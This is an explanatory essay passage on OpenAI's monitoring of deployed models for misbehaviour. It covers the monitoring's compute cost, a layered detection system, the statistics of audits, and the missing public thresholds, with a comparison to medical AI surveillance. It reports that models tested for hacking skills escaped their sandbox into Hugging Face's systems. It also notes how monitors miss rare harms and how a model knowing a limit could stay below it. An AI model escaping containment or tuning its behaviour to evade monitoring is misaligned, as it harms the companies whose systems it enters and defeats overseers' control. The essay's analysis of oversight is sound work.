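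Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that two more individual events led to a larger pause in August 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, tests of the unreleased model Astra gave such strong results that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The framework sets limits in advance, but they apply to what a model can do, and the pause was not a response to a change in how often models misbehaved.

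Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that only wanted to track a rate could monitor a random tenth of the sessions, which might reduce the extra cost to about 2%. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the company would take roughly ten times as long to detect a change and would miss nine out of ten individual escapes. OpenAI wants to stop escapes while they are happening, so it has to monitor every session.

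### Rates without published limits

OpenAI's later accounts describe more layers of the same approach. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond, and OpenAI says the aim is to let them intervene before an incident escalates. The company also checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

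Audits of this kind can easily miss rare harms. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitor had passed and found nothing wrong, the monitor could still be missing misbehaviour in one session in 1,000. Among 30 million sessions, that would be 30,000, or 30 times the number of moderate alerts in the March figures. Testing the monitor with simulated attacks requires far less reading, but it is informative only if the attacks resemble what a misbehaving model would do.

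In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* presented outcome-rate monitoring alongside fixed tests, Deployment Simulation and audits in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI has also published misalignment reports since September that describe individual cases.

In its accounts from March and July, OpenAI does not commit to act if any of these rates passes a set limit. If any other developer has published such a commitment for misbehaviour in use, it is not well known. The leading companies' safety frameworks mostly tie their commitments to dangerous capabilities. A company may have internal limits, and it has a reason to keep them secret, because a model or a hostile user who knew a limit could try to stay below it. But an outside overseer cannot check whether a company kept to a limit it never disclosed. One compromise would be to give the exact figure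 to a regulator and publish only the kinds of behaviour it covers and what the company will do if the limit is passed.

Medical AI has had longer to develop such commitments, and the FDA's guidance emphasises monitoring a product's performance in actual use. Yet a review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. Some hospitals may monitor tools that have no such plan, and some makers may not follow the plans they have. According to Dolin and colleagues, clinicians usually check tools manually and sporadically, and look mostly at average performance. They warn that by the time clinicians notice a decline, it may already have done significant harm.
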